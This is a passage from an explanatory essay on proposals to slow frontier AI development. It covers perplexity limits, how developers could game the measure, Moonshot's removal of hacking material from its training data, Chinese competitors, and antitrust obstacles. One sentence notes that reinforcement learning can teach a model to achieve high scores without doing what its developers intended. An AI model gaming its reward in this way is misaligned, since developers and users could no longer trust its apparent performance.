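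In that later stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A graph from OpenAI shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

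In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it is, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever it did not cover.

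According to Lorica, Anthropic warned about this shift of effort but also said companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted, so a limit that encourages more of it might make models harder to trust. As with GenX, the substitute could have harms of its own, so a rule could slow AI down and still increase the danger at a given level of ability.

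Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model gives the correct token zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite. A very capable model could therefore appear far from the limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary research. For example, a company might switch to a training method that doesn't predict the next token, or change how it divides text into tokens.

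Even honest developers can get different scores for the same skill. One model might treat a word as a single token and give it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another might split the word into two tokens and give each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Larsen and his coauthors think a third party could fix most such problems with a shared test, though the auditors would need access to each company's data and training code.

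They also answer the objection about reinforcement learning. They concede that a limit covering half the problem is incomplete, but argue that developers could add limits on other kinds of progress later, and that having any shared standard would make this easier. This is a good reply if companies treat the perplexity limit as the first of several, but less convincing if they stop there, because it is plausible, according to the same paper, that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

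### Moonshot removes some hacking material

The Chinese company Moonshot provided a small test of what a developer loses by restraining itself without an agreement. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. A month later the model led all open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

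A company can therefore hold back part of a dangerous capability and still lead its class. But Moonshot did not give up much. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement it could have had. A general index also doesn't measure customer demand. Security firms might have paid more for the stronger version, and nobody can observe how it would have sold.

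The case also concerns one skill that most users never need. Removing it left the model's performance on other tasks largely intact, whereas a waiting period or a perplexity limit would hold back every ability, so the penalty is likely to be much larger. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so some buyers may restore the skill Moonshot removed.

### Developers outside an agreement

If the leading American companies agreed on a limit, the most important competitors not bound by it would be Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. These models trail the leading closed models by some months. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a six-week delay would cut the American lead by about a quarter, and a year-long limit would probably eliminate it.

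Two things could change this figure in opposite directions. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so they might also slow down if the leaders did. But American companies under a perplexity limit would keep looking for better training methods without using them. Larsen and his coauthors call this unused progress an overhang, and they would limit research on pretraining methods too, because rivals could steal the progress or a company could leave the agreement and quickly return to where it would have been. A limit on research is much harder to police than a limit on perplexity scores.

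A temporary limit can still be useful despite an overhang. A year of delay followed by a sudden jump still leaves a year for safety work, and Larsen and his coauthors think the limit does harm only if the jump is dangerous enough to outweigh that time. However, the overhang means that ending a limit could be riskier than keeping it.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its perplexity, as Ivanov did, so outsiders could partly check a Chinese developer's compliance without entering its offices. They could not check a stronger model that the developer did not release.

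So far, the cooperation has been between governments. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side learn about an accident, but it does not limit what either may build. Moonshot's choice suggests that at least one Chinese company worries about misuse, though it acted alone and in response to a different kind of risk. No Chinese developer has publicly accepted a waiting period or a perplexity limit.

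Amodei would keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China, because he does not want to rely on Chinese goodwill. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A larger lead gives American companies more time to work on safety before leakage makes their restraint pointless. But China may see the controls as an attempt to hold it back and be less willing to sign an agreement.

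### Whether rivals may lawfully agree

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement.

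Good intentions may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies can't justify a restraint under the Sherman Act by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that this claim has to be made to Congress.

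Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers would differ greatly because it would restrain a danger instead of a safety feature. The developers could also claim the treaty's exemption for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but would have to prove that they met its conditions.

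Without a new statute, companies still have several options:

- **Separate promises.** Each company can announce its own limit, as Anthropic did with its waiting period. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal in these terms, with each lab adopting the limit individually. The risk grows if rivals privately settle the number first.
- **A shared measure.** Agreeing on how to calculate perplexity through an open standards process is safer than agreeing on how low it may go.
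- **Joint lobbying.** American law generally lets competitors campaign together for a statute, even one that would restrain them all.
- **Advance advice.** Companies can describe a plan to the US Department of Justice and ask whether it intends to sue.

AI companies have agreed under a White House accord on superintelligence to develop standards and best practices, but encouragement from officials does not generally protect companies from antitrust claims. They need Congress to grant a firm exemption from antitrust law.

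Separate promises could be enough if the developers are in the assurance game described earlier, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need a contract or a law with penalties. A private contract is the arrangement most likely to be illegal.

### Self-interest and weak limits

Skeptics doubt that the companies want the limits they propose. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic proposal for global coordination was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of hype and of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests.

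There are reasons to suspect self-interest. Frequent risk assessments, audits and on-site evaluators cost a large company little compared with its revenue, but they could be a serious burden for a new one. A limit on perplexity seems to work against the leaders, because it holds them back first and lets weaker rivals catch up, but it also stops any newcomer from overtaking them. Much depends on where the limit is set. If OpenAI already has an unreleased model just short of it, the rule would protect OpenAI's position for as long as the rule lasted. OpenAI has not proposed a number, so nobody can yet tell whom the limit would favor.

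Some details suggest that the developers are not acting purely out of self-interest. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where it stood. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with it. A company that wanted only protection from regulation would ask for a law that stopped states from going further and shielded compliant companies from liability.

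The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both of those positions and thanked OpenAI for its data, but he thinks the companies are aiming too low. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate" and notes that the company accelerates the race to superintelligence by taking part in it. In his view, Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The waiting period supports his view that the steps so far are too small, since 14 days per model is tiny compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

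Others doubt that the companies can reach any agreement. Altman recently described to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry has discussed. According to The Information's *OpenAI's ‘Pacing 2.0' Problem*, the company will find it hard to slow AI down, and harder still to get every frontier developer to do it together. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about what to measure. Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would also have to accept the measure, the limit and someone to check compliance, and any one of them could gain customers by refusing.
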